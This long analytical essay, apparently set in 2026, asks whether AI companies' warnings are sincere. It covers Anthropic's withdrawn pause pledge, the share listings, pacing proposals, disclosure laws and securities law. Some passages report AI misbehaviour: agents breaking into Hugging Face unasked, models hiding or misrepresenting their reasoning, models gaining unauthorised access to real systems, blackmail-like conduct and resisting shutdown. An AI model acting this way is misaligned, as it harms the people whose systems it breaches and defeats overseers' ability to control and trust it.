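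Recent results make LeCun's low opinion of the models harder to defend. An unreleased version of Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Astra wrote a working attack on a widely used browser. Someone could accept both results and still think extinction very unlikely, because neither establishes that AI will escape human control. The Hugging Face break-in bears more directly on control, because nobody had asked the agents to attack that company.

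### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic had a better answer to the objection until 24 February 2026, when it withdrew its commitment to pause. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the commitment applied if the company could not provide the safeguards that its Responsible Scaling Policy required for a given level of capability.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models exist by the time such trials finish. Second, policymakers in Washington had come to care more about competitiveness than about safety. Third, one company alone might be unable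 to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report's judgement that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets public safety goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as binding. The company also promised a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

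Anthropic also repeated the argument against pausing alone, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). But that argument was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic says it hoped then that its thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act by the time the requirements became too hard to meet alone, but that they did not. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

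The change is strong evidence about incentives. Anthropic gave up the promise as competition increased, before reaching the levels at which keeping it would have been hardest. Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was replacing hard commitments with arguments whose merits it would judge itself.

Anthropic's withdrawal of the promise is weaker evidence about sincerity. A cynical company could have kept the promise in name by defining the next level's safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. Anthropic considered this and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Withdrawing the promise openly was more honest, but it removed the commitment that came closest to answering the objection. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four later versions by 8 July.

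### Warnings and stock-market filings in June

The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* contrasts the companies' warnings with their commercial activities at the time.

| Date in June 2026 | Warning or proposal | Commercial step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Anthropic files confidentially to list its shares |
| 4 | Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself* | – |
| 8 | OpenAI proposes an international body with the power to slow AI development | OpenAI files confidentially to list its shares |
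| 9 | – | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 |
| 10 | Amodei calls for binding regulation | – |

In its paper, Anthropic warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, and documented how far the company had already gone in that direction. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. In one recurring test, a model speeds up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

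The paper argued only that the world should have the option to slow down or pause, although Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause only if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way that outsiders could verify. This would require an agreement between several companies in several countries, with rules for what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. According to the paper, checking compliance would be very hard, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

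Releasing Fable 5 five days later did not break this offer, since nobody had met its conditions. The Next Web suggests that the companies may have sincerely wanted rules that would bind their rivals too, or may have wanted "reputational insurance" that committed them to nothing. The dates fit either explanation, and they are weak evidence of a publicity campaign because a share listing takes months to prepare and both companies had warned about AI long before June.

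A stock market listing makes a voluntary pause harder, because shareholders expect regular growth. Amodei had described the incentive problem in January, in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His warning, which applies to his own company as much as to any other, was that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year and was "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would struggle to restrain it at all.

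In his June essay, Amodei proposed requiring technical tests of the most advanced models, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. The requirement would apply to every American developer at once, so a company could support it more easily than it could pause alone, whether or not its warnings are sincere.

### Coxon resigns and Hubinger agrees with him

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In posts that reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence.

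Coxon also explained why people who feared AI were still building it. Many at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. Coxon rejected this reasoning and wrote that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He argued that anyone rushing to solve alignment during a race should be extraordinarily confident that there was no better way. He thought that the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement between American companies easier to reach, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

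Hubinger agreed with Coxon, who had left Anthropic, that AI might kill everyone, but he stayed at the company, which he believed was trying its best. This is good evidence that someone can sincerely fear AI and still build it. Hubinger's frankness is also hard to explain as marketing, since few investors would want to hear shortly before a listing that the company has no plan for its central technical problem.

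None of this makes the 10% figure reliable. Hubinger offered it as a personal view, not a calculation. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he also stressed that current models pose little risk, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that helps build its successors.

In the same article, Samuel Marks said that commercial pressure was one reason companies were pushing ahead. Marks leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check, but he was speaking for himself. Amodei's essays put more weight on authoritarian rivals, the benefits of AI and the influence of a responsible leader. Anthropic responded to the controversy by defending its safeguards and calling for a "lawful, verifiable" way for the industry to pace releases.

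At the start of September, Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos after customers complained that they refused too many legitimate requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* that the safeguards would now intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions and about 60% less often on hacking for some users. More accurate filters could achieve part of this reduction without increasing the number of dangerous requests that get through. But a company that loses sales when its filters are too strict always has a reason to loosen them.

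OpenAI's leaders also sent mixed messages. Three days after the company released Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two days after that, OpenAI announced that a more powerful, unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems.

### Amodei asks the industry to slow down

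A few days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI was helping to build it, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because he gave a time frame, people will be able to judge by September 2027 at least whether AI has gained that ability.

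Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei explained that "pacing" meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

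Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares. A limit on speed can help the leader by stopping rivals from catching up. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company therefore risks much less by proposing a joint slowdown than by slowing down alone, so the proposal is weaker evidence of its sincerity. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably even though a slowdown might have hurt their companies, but their approval did not commit them to anything.

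Letting in outside evaluators is better evidence. The evaluators had started work by November, when Amodei's second essay proposed legislation requiring outside evaluators at other companies, along with audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Amodei also makes a new promise to stop in that essay. He believes that AI can be built safely, and adds in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He names no test there that would change his mind. The new promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, whereas the promise to pause in the old policy depended on capability levels and safeguards that outsiders could at least partly check.

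### Proposed limits and worried staff

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers promise not to cross common limits until they reach a particular safety milestone, such as a replacement for the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He expected major new abilities to appear once a model's log-perplexity, its average prediction error per token, fell to about 0.68–0.7. He left the industry to agree on the first limit.

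His measure depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 104 each. One divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160. Their errors per token are 0.80 and 0.65, so only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.7. Measuring the error per character would fix this, but companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

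Pachocki also published OpenAI's perplexity measurements, although they would give competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for sharing them "at a real cost to itself". The measurements are better evidence of good faith than the proposal is, because rivals can use them whether or not anyone agrees to a limit.

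Two days later, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) described the dispute over unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Mills's sources said that the most advanced models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profit first.

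The report supports Coxon's claim that the fear inside the companies is real, but it doesn't show how widespread that fear is. Mills's sources were a small fraction of the two companies' employees, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. She did not publish the tests behind their fears. OpenAI told her that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

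Some insiders suggested keeping the most powerful models inside the companies and selling only products made with them. Customers would then have no direct access to a model that might be unsafe, but the company could still use it to build a stronger one. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

### When a call for joint restraint is a real offer

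A company can sincerely want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone, as Careful does with the original estimates. But a company that doesn't intend to stop can also say it wants everyone to stop, then set conditions for stopping that nobody will ever meet.

Verification is the condition most open to abuse. In the two-company case, a joint pause reduces the risk to 3%. If Hasty cheats, Careful has in effect stopped alone, and the risk is 15%. If Careful keeps building, the risk is 12.5%, so it should accept the pause if it thinks Hasty has more than about a 21% chance of keeping its word. Even if Hasty's risk were 40% with or without a rival, a 48% chance would be enough. A company that demands near-certainty must be weighing something besides the risk of catastrophe, such as its market position, or must think its rival is far more dangerous than itself.

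A company's lobbying also helps show how seriously it takes its own warnings, because a law can bind its rivals and remove the excuse that it would be stopping alone. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. If he is right, OpenAI was resisting one of the tools for verifying a joint slowdown. Anthropic has supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, though these demand much less of it than a slowdown would.

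A developer risks little by making an offer that depends on the US government while US officials reject a pause. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that OpenAI's leaders said on 30 November that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment. Taken literally, this is a promise to stop in some circumstances, but OpenAI would presumably decide when those circumstances had arisen.

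OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's sincerity without waiting for a treaty with China. One of them could publish a specific limit, name an outside evaluator, and offer to keep its largest training run below that limit for three months if the other did the same. Competition law might require them to get the government's permission, which they could request publicly. If the other company refused, that would not prove it insincere, but it would have to explain which terms it could not accept.

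## What the law requires developers to say, and forbids

Until recently, developers could choose whether to publish warnings about their models, and they risked little more than criticism either way. California, New York and the European Union have since written rules requiring the largest developers to report certain risks and incidents. American securities law also penalises companies that mislead investors, which matters more now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. Because these rules punish some false statements, readers can trust some parts of what a company publishes more than others.

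### Duties in California, New York and the European Union

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

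These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. By the day they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

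New York's RAISE Act copies much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. One of the biggest differences, according to the law firm Davis Polk, is that developers must report incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California allows. New York is still setting up enforcement. Its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office began registering developers on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

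The EU's AI Act (2024) covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) turns these duties into specific steps and deadlines. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused when the code came out, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

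| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Deadline after an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
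| What stays confidential | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Incident reports | Full risk reports, though the public may get a summary |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ enormously. If Anthropic's revenue continued for a year at its rate in the second quarter of 2026, 3% of it would be about $1.4 billion. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, which the company earned in less than 12 minutes at that rate.

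These deadlines start when something goes wrong, not when a developer discovers that a model is dangerous. OpenAI warned on 7 August that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold, and released the model on 3 September. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the release date, so the public warning four weeks earlier was voluntary. If a developer never releases a dangerous model, California officials may learn of the danger from a quarterly summary, but the public has no right to see that summary.

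SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. The theft of a model or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. LawAI therefore doubted that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill shows that late amendments limited several categories to incidents that cause harm. The amendments also made developers' assessments of internal risks confidential. The EU code's reporting requirement is broader, giving developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not it injures anyone.

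The public will have little information to check a company's account of an incident against. From 2027, California will publish only anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's incident reports are also exempt from public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

SB 53's rule on redaction is more useful to outsiders. A developer can remove sensitive details from the documents it has to publish, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. So if a company says it has redacted evidence, that evidence must exist, and the attorney general could later demand it in a lawsuit.

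A court or Congress could still override the two state laws. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. The order can't repeal a state law by itself. States have kept legislating, and an Illinois law will also take effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

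### Whether California's ban covers exaggeration

SB 53 forbids a developer from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models", or about how it manages that risk. This covers exaggerating or inventing a danger as well as downplaying or hiding one. The act's list of purposes supports this reading, since it calls for "timely and accurate information", and an inflated warning isn't accurate.

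Winning a case over exaggeration would be much harder. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, which protects a company that sincerely overestimates its model based on decent evidence. The ban also covers only statements about catastrophic risk as the act defines it. If Anthropic had exaggerated how many software flaws Claude Mythos Preview had found, a court would first have to decide whether a count of flaws is a statement about catastrophic risk.

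Suppose a developer announces that its model can shut down a national power grid, but its own records show that the model failed in all 50 attempts against a simulated grid and that its engineers objected to the announcement. The developer has probably broken the law, because the claim concerns a cyberattack that could easily do $1 billion of damage and the records make it hard to plead good faith. If the developer had instead run two inconclusive tests and said only that it "cannot rule out" such an attack, the statement would be true, even if it attracted a lot of publicity.

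Only the attorney general can sue, and only large developers face a penalty. An attorney general also has more reason to pursue a company that hid a danger than one that exaggerated a danger, because a hidden danger is more likely to leave identifiable victims. Legislators also weakened the rule before passing it, with late amendments that added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

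No other jurisdiction goes further. New York's act contains the same ban, but Davis Polk points out that it provides no way to enforce the part about catastrophic risk. The EU can fine a developer for giving the Commission misleading information in reply to a formal request, but that power doesn't cover dramatic claims in a blog post.

A ban on misleading statements might also discourage honest warnings. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes the argument that a company's safest course is now to avoid discussing catastrophic risk in interviews and posts, especially if its view is unpopular. The good-faith exemption should reassure most honest speakers, and a large developer can't stay silent in the reports the act requires. But lawyers will probably prefer that executives say less elsewhere, and the reports are harder for ordinary people to read than interviews and posts.

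### What securities law punishes

Securities law is older and has larger penalties, but it protects investors rather than the public. Its main test is whether a fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. A 1% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion, so an unlikely danger can still be material.

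The rules are strictest for a registration statement, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue the company over a material falsehood or omission in that filing without proving intent to deceive. For other public statements, such as interviews and product announcements, they generally have to prove intent or recklessness. Outside a filing, a company that stays silent is mostly safe from such suits. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over silence alone. The omission must make some other statement misleading.

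Courts also tolerate **puffery**, sales talk too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Calling a model "frighteningly powerful" is probably puffery, but saying it wrote 181 working attacks on a browser is a factual claim that can be false. Opinions fall between the two. Under *Omnicare* (2015), an opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company doesn't hold it or leaves out facts that undermine it, but it isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong.

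The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has punished companies for overstating their AI, a practice known as "AI washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over claims about AI that the SEC found false or misleading. The following year, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when human contractors did the work.

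These cases were about exaggerated usefulness, and no regulator appears to have brought one over exaggerated danger. The same law could apply, because a warning about hacking is also a claim about what the product can do. If a listed company said its model could break into any bank, knowing the model had failed every test, investors who bought shares because of the claim could sue when the truth came out and the price fell. A bank that spent millions preparing for such an attack could not use the same law, because it bought no shares.

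### Anthropic's prospectus

The risk factors section takes up 93 of the 335 pages in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026. The equivalent section in SpaceX's filing ran to 38 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The SEC requires a company to describe the material factors that make its shares risky, discourages generic warnings, and asks for a short summary if the section runs past 15 pages.

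A long risk section is weak evidence of danger. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But the second-longest section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

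The most quoted phrase is the warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The full sentence, printed in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), is much more cautious. It says that people inside and outside Anthropic have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such risks if developers and users don't take appropriate precautions. People have raised those concerns, so the sentence would be true even if every concern were mistaken. It also gives no probability. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

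Lawyers have good reasons to include such a warning whatever the company believes. A specific warning accompanying a forecast can defeat a lawsuit over it, and investors have little ground to complain about a danger they were told of. Suppose 99% of companies that feared their own technology would include the warning, and 90% of those that didn't. A reader who thought it 50% likely that Anthropic was sincere should then raise that estimate only to about 52% after seeing the warning.

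The warning isn't standard, though. Mills describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to go to such extremes in a filing, which suggests that lawyers wouldn't write such a warning for just any technology company. But Anthropic's leaders had been talking about extinction for years, and leaving the subject out would have exposed the company to a lawsuit if disaster struck. The warning therefore adds little to what they had already said.

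Before the filing, The State of AI argued that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss, and that the company would have to describe it in a document its directors sign. The filing did make false statements riskier. Anthropic responded, as most companies would, by wording its largest claim so that it could hardly be false.

Statements about past events are better evidence. Anthropic disclosed in the filing that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. In one case, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic wrote that it found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also wrote that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling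 blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down.

Anthropic had strong legal reasons to include these incidents, because a company can mislead investors by warning that something "could" happen when it already has. In 2024 the technology company Unisys paid a $4 million penalty after the SEC found that it had described cyberattacks as hypothetical despite knowing of two break-ins. A company is also unlikely to invent an embarrassing incident just before selling shares. The incidents are therefore almost certainly real, though the explanation that the models were only pursuing their assigned tasks is Anthropic's own.

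Several other passages are more specific than the line about humanity:

- Anthropic's most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons.
- People have already got around its safeguards, which it calls incomplete.
- Its models increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work.
- Its models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are.

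The first passage is a stronger statement than "cannot rule out," although the word "could" keeps it tentative. Anthropic would have much to lose by understating these problems in the filing. Exaggerating them carries less legal risk, since shareholders usually lose nothing when things turn out better than they were told to expect. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason not to exaggerate, because customers and investors don't want to hear that the safeguards fail.

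The SEC doesn't vouch for what a company says in its registration statement. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged whether the document is accurate or adequate.

The prospectus also leaves out dangers that don't threaten Anthropic's finances. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that it counts harms only as costs to shareholders. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills that can follow. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, wants Anthropic to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" covering harms to everyone else. He maintains a register of such harms, so he is partly promoting his own project, but he is right that a document for investors is a poor guide to risks for the public. He also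 points to a passage in which Anthropic treats speaking openly about danger as a risk factor, warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

### Employees who report dangers

Employees can often tell whether a warning matches the test results long before any regulator can. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Since exaggerating a catastrophic risk can violate the act, the protection should extend to an employee who reports that the company's public warning is invented. Such an employee might have the internal messages needed to prove the exaggeration.

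The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or other covered employees who can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

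Many of the people who have raised alarms would fall outside these rules. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, which probably isn't a covered job, and he addressed the public rather than an official. In November, employees described unreleased models to journalists, which the act doesn't protect. Contractors lost their protection in the late amendments. California's general whistleblower law still covers employees in jobs the act doesn't cover if they report violations to the authorities.

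New York's act has no whistleblower protection. The EU's AI Act extends existing EU whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act. In the United States, federal securities law protects employees who tell the SEC about suspected securities violations, and the SEC can pay them 10% to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. Since Anthropic's listing, its employees also have federal protection for reporting suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor. But these federal laws apply to misleading investors, so an employee who thinks a model is dangerous would have to rely on other laws if the company has been honest with investors about it.

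### The US accord and the Manchester Compact

The main federal commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

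The auditors will therefore be in place up to a month before the standards are due. Financial auditors, by comparison, check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules, and a regulator inspects the auditors of listed companies. Until the standards appear, outsiders can't tell whether an AI auditor will examine the evidence behind a company's warnings or only confirm that the company has a safety team.

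A voluntary promise can have legal consequences once a company talks about it. A developer that falsely announced that an auditor had approved its safeguards against catastrophic risk could violate SB 53, and if the company were publicly traded, investors could also sue. The accord may matter most because it gives companies specific claims to make that someone can later prove false.

Britain wants an international agreement first. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement could reach developers that no single state's law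 does. But the group works by consensus and cannot fine anyone, so an agreement is more likely to contain broad principles than deadlines.

Burnham has indicated that those principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September. A compact would probably do more for disclosure if it settled practical details that California, New York and the EU handle differently, such as what counts as an incident and how many days a developer has to report it. It could also set a deadline for reporting a dangerous capability before anyone is harmed.

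## How to write and read a credible warning

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to report certain dangers, but they mostly let the company decide how to word a public warning. Statisticians, health agencies and weather forecasters have been wording warnings for much longer, and research on how people respond offers some guidance for AI. The main difficulty is that catastrophic AI risk has no long record of forecasts to compare with outcomes.

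### Admitting uncertainty

Companies and officials often fear that people will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing an official figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000 for unemployment), or a sentence saying the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who wrote the report.

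Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues ran similar experiments with Covid-19 statistics, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). In one, 2,309 British adults read either an estimate of current daily deaths or a forecast for the following week. The table shows average trust on a seven-point scale.

| What people rated | Figure alone | Figure with a range | Figure with a verbal statement |
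|---|---|---|---|
| The number (2020, first experiment) | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| The report's writers (same experiment) | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |
| Covid-19 deaths, current and forecast (2023) | 4.12 | 4.23 | 3.76 |

None of the differences between the first two columns is statistically significant. But when van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, while the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. On the BBC website, 1,531 readers rated an article on unemployment. Those who saw a range thought the figure was less certain but did not trust it less.

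An AI developer therefore probably loses little trust by reporting that a model succeeded in three of ten attempts. "We cannot rule out" is closer to the verbal statement, because it admits doubt without measuring it. Single words such as "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but only because readers didn't notice any uncertainty. Readers could miss a "may" in an AI warning just as easily. In August, at least one news story reported as a finding what OpenAI had called only a possibility.

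These results may not carry over to predictions of catastrophe. Statisticians calculate a range from survey data, and the Covid-19 modellers had daily counts of deaths. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for human civilisation is a personal judgement, but people may not notice the difference. In the second experiment, participants who saw a range half or twice as wide did not find the figure any more or less certain, so people might trust an invented range as much as one calculated from data. The participants were also rating official statistics, which come from agencies with nothing to sell.

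### Informing and persuading

In a 2020 *Nature* article, Blastland and colleagues proposed five rules for communicating evidence. Communicators should inform people rather than persuade them, give benefits and risks without false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misunderstandings in advance.

In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), Kerr, Schneider and colleagues tested the five rules together on 2,928 British adults who had not yet had a Covid-19 vaccine. Some read a persuasive text adapted from the National Health Service's website, and others read a balanced version that followed the rules. Average trust was 5.28 for the persuasive text and 5.39 for the balanced one, which is not a significant difference. But people who doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced text more and felt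 less angry while reading it.

In a second experiment, about nuclear power, people trusted the balanced text more overall, but the persuasive text produced stronger support for nuclear power. A one-sided message may therefore work better for a company that mainly wants customers or new laws, but a balanced one is better for a developer that wants sceptics to take a warning seriously.

Admitting that evidence is weak can make a warning less persuasive. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19* describes two trials in which people who were told that the evidence for wearing eye protection was low quality trusted the information less, and were less willing to wear eye protection, than people who were told it was high quality. That response is reasonable, but it gives a developer with preliminary results a motive to leave out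 how preliminary they are.

The rules suit some AI warnings better than others. People can weigh the benefits and risks of vaccines and nuclear power using a large body of evidence, but there is very little evidence about an AI catastrophe. When a browser has a serious flaw, its users need an instruction to install the update more than they need a balanced discussion. Because Kerr and colleagues changed the texts in several ways at once, their trials also can't show which rule matters most.

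### False alarms

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and forecasters worry that people who have sheltered for nothing will ignore the next warning. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for this effect in US casualties from 1986 to 2004. They compared areas by the share of warnings that were false alarms, allowing for factors such as the strength of each tornado. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. Longer notice reduced casualties, but this effect was about the same size as that of false alarms, so Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties by catching more tornadoes if doing so meant more false alarms.

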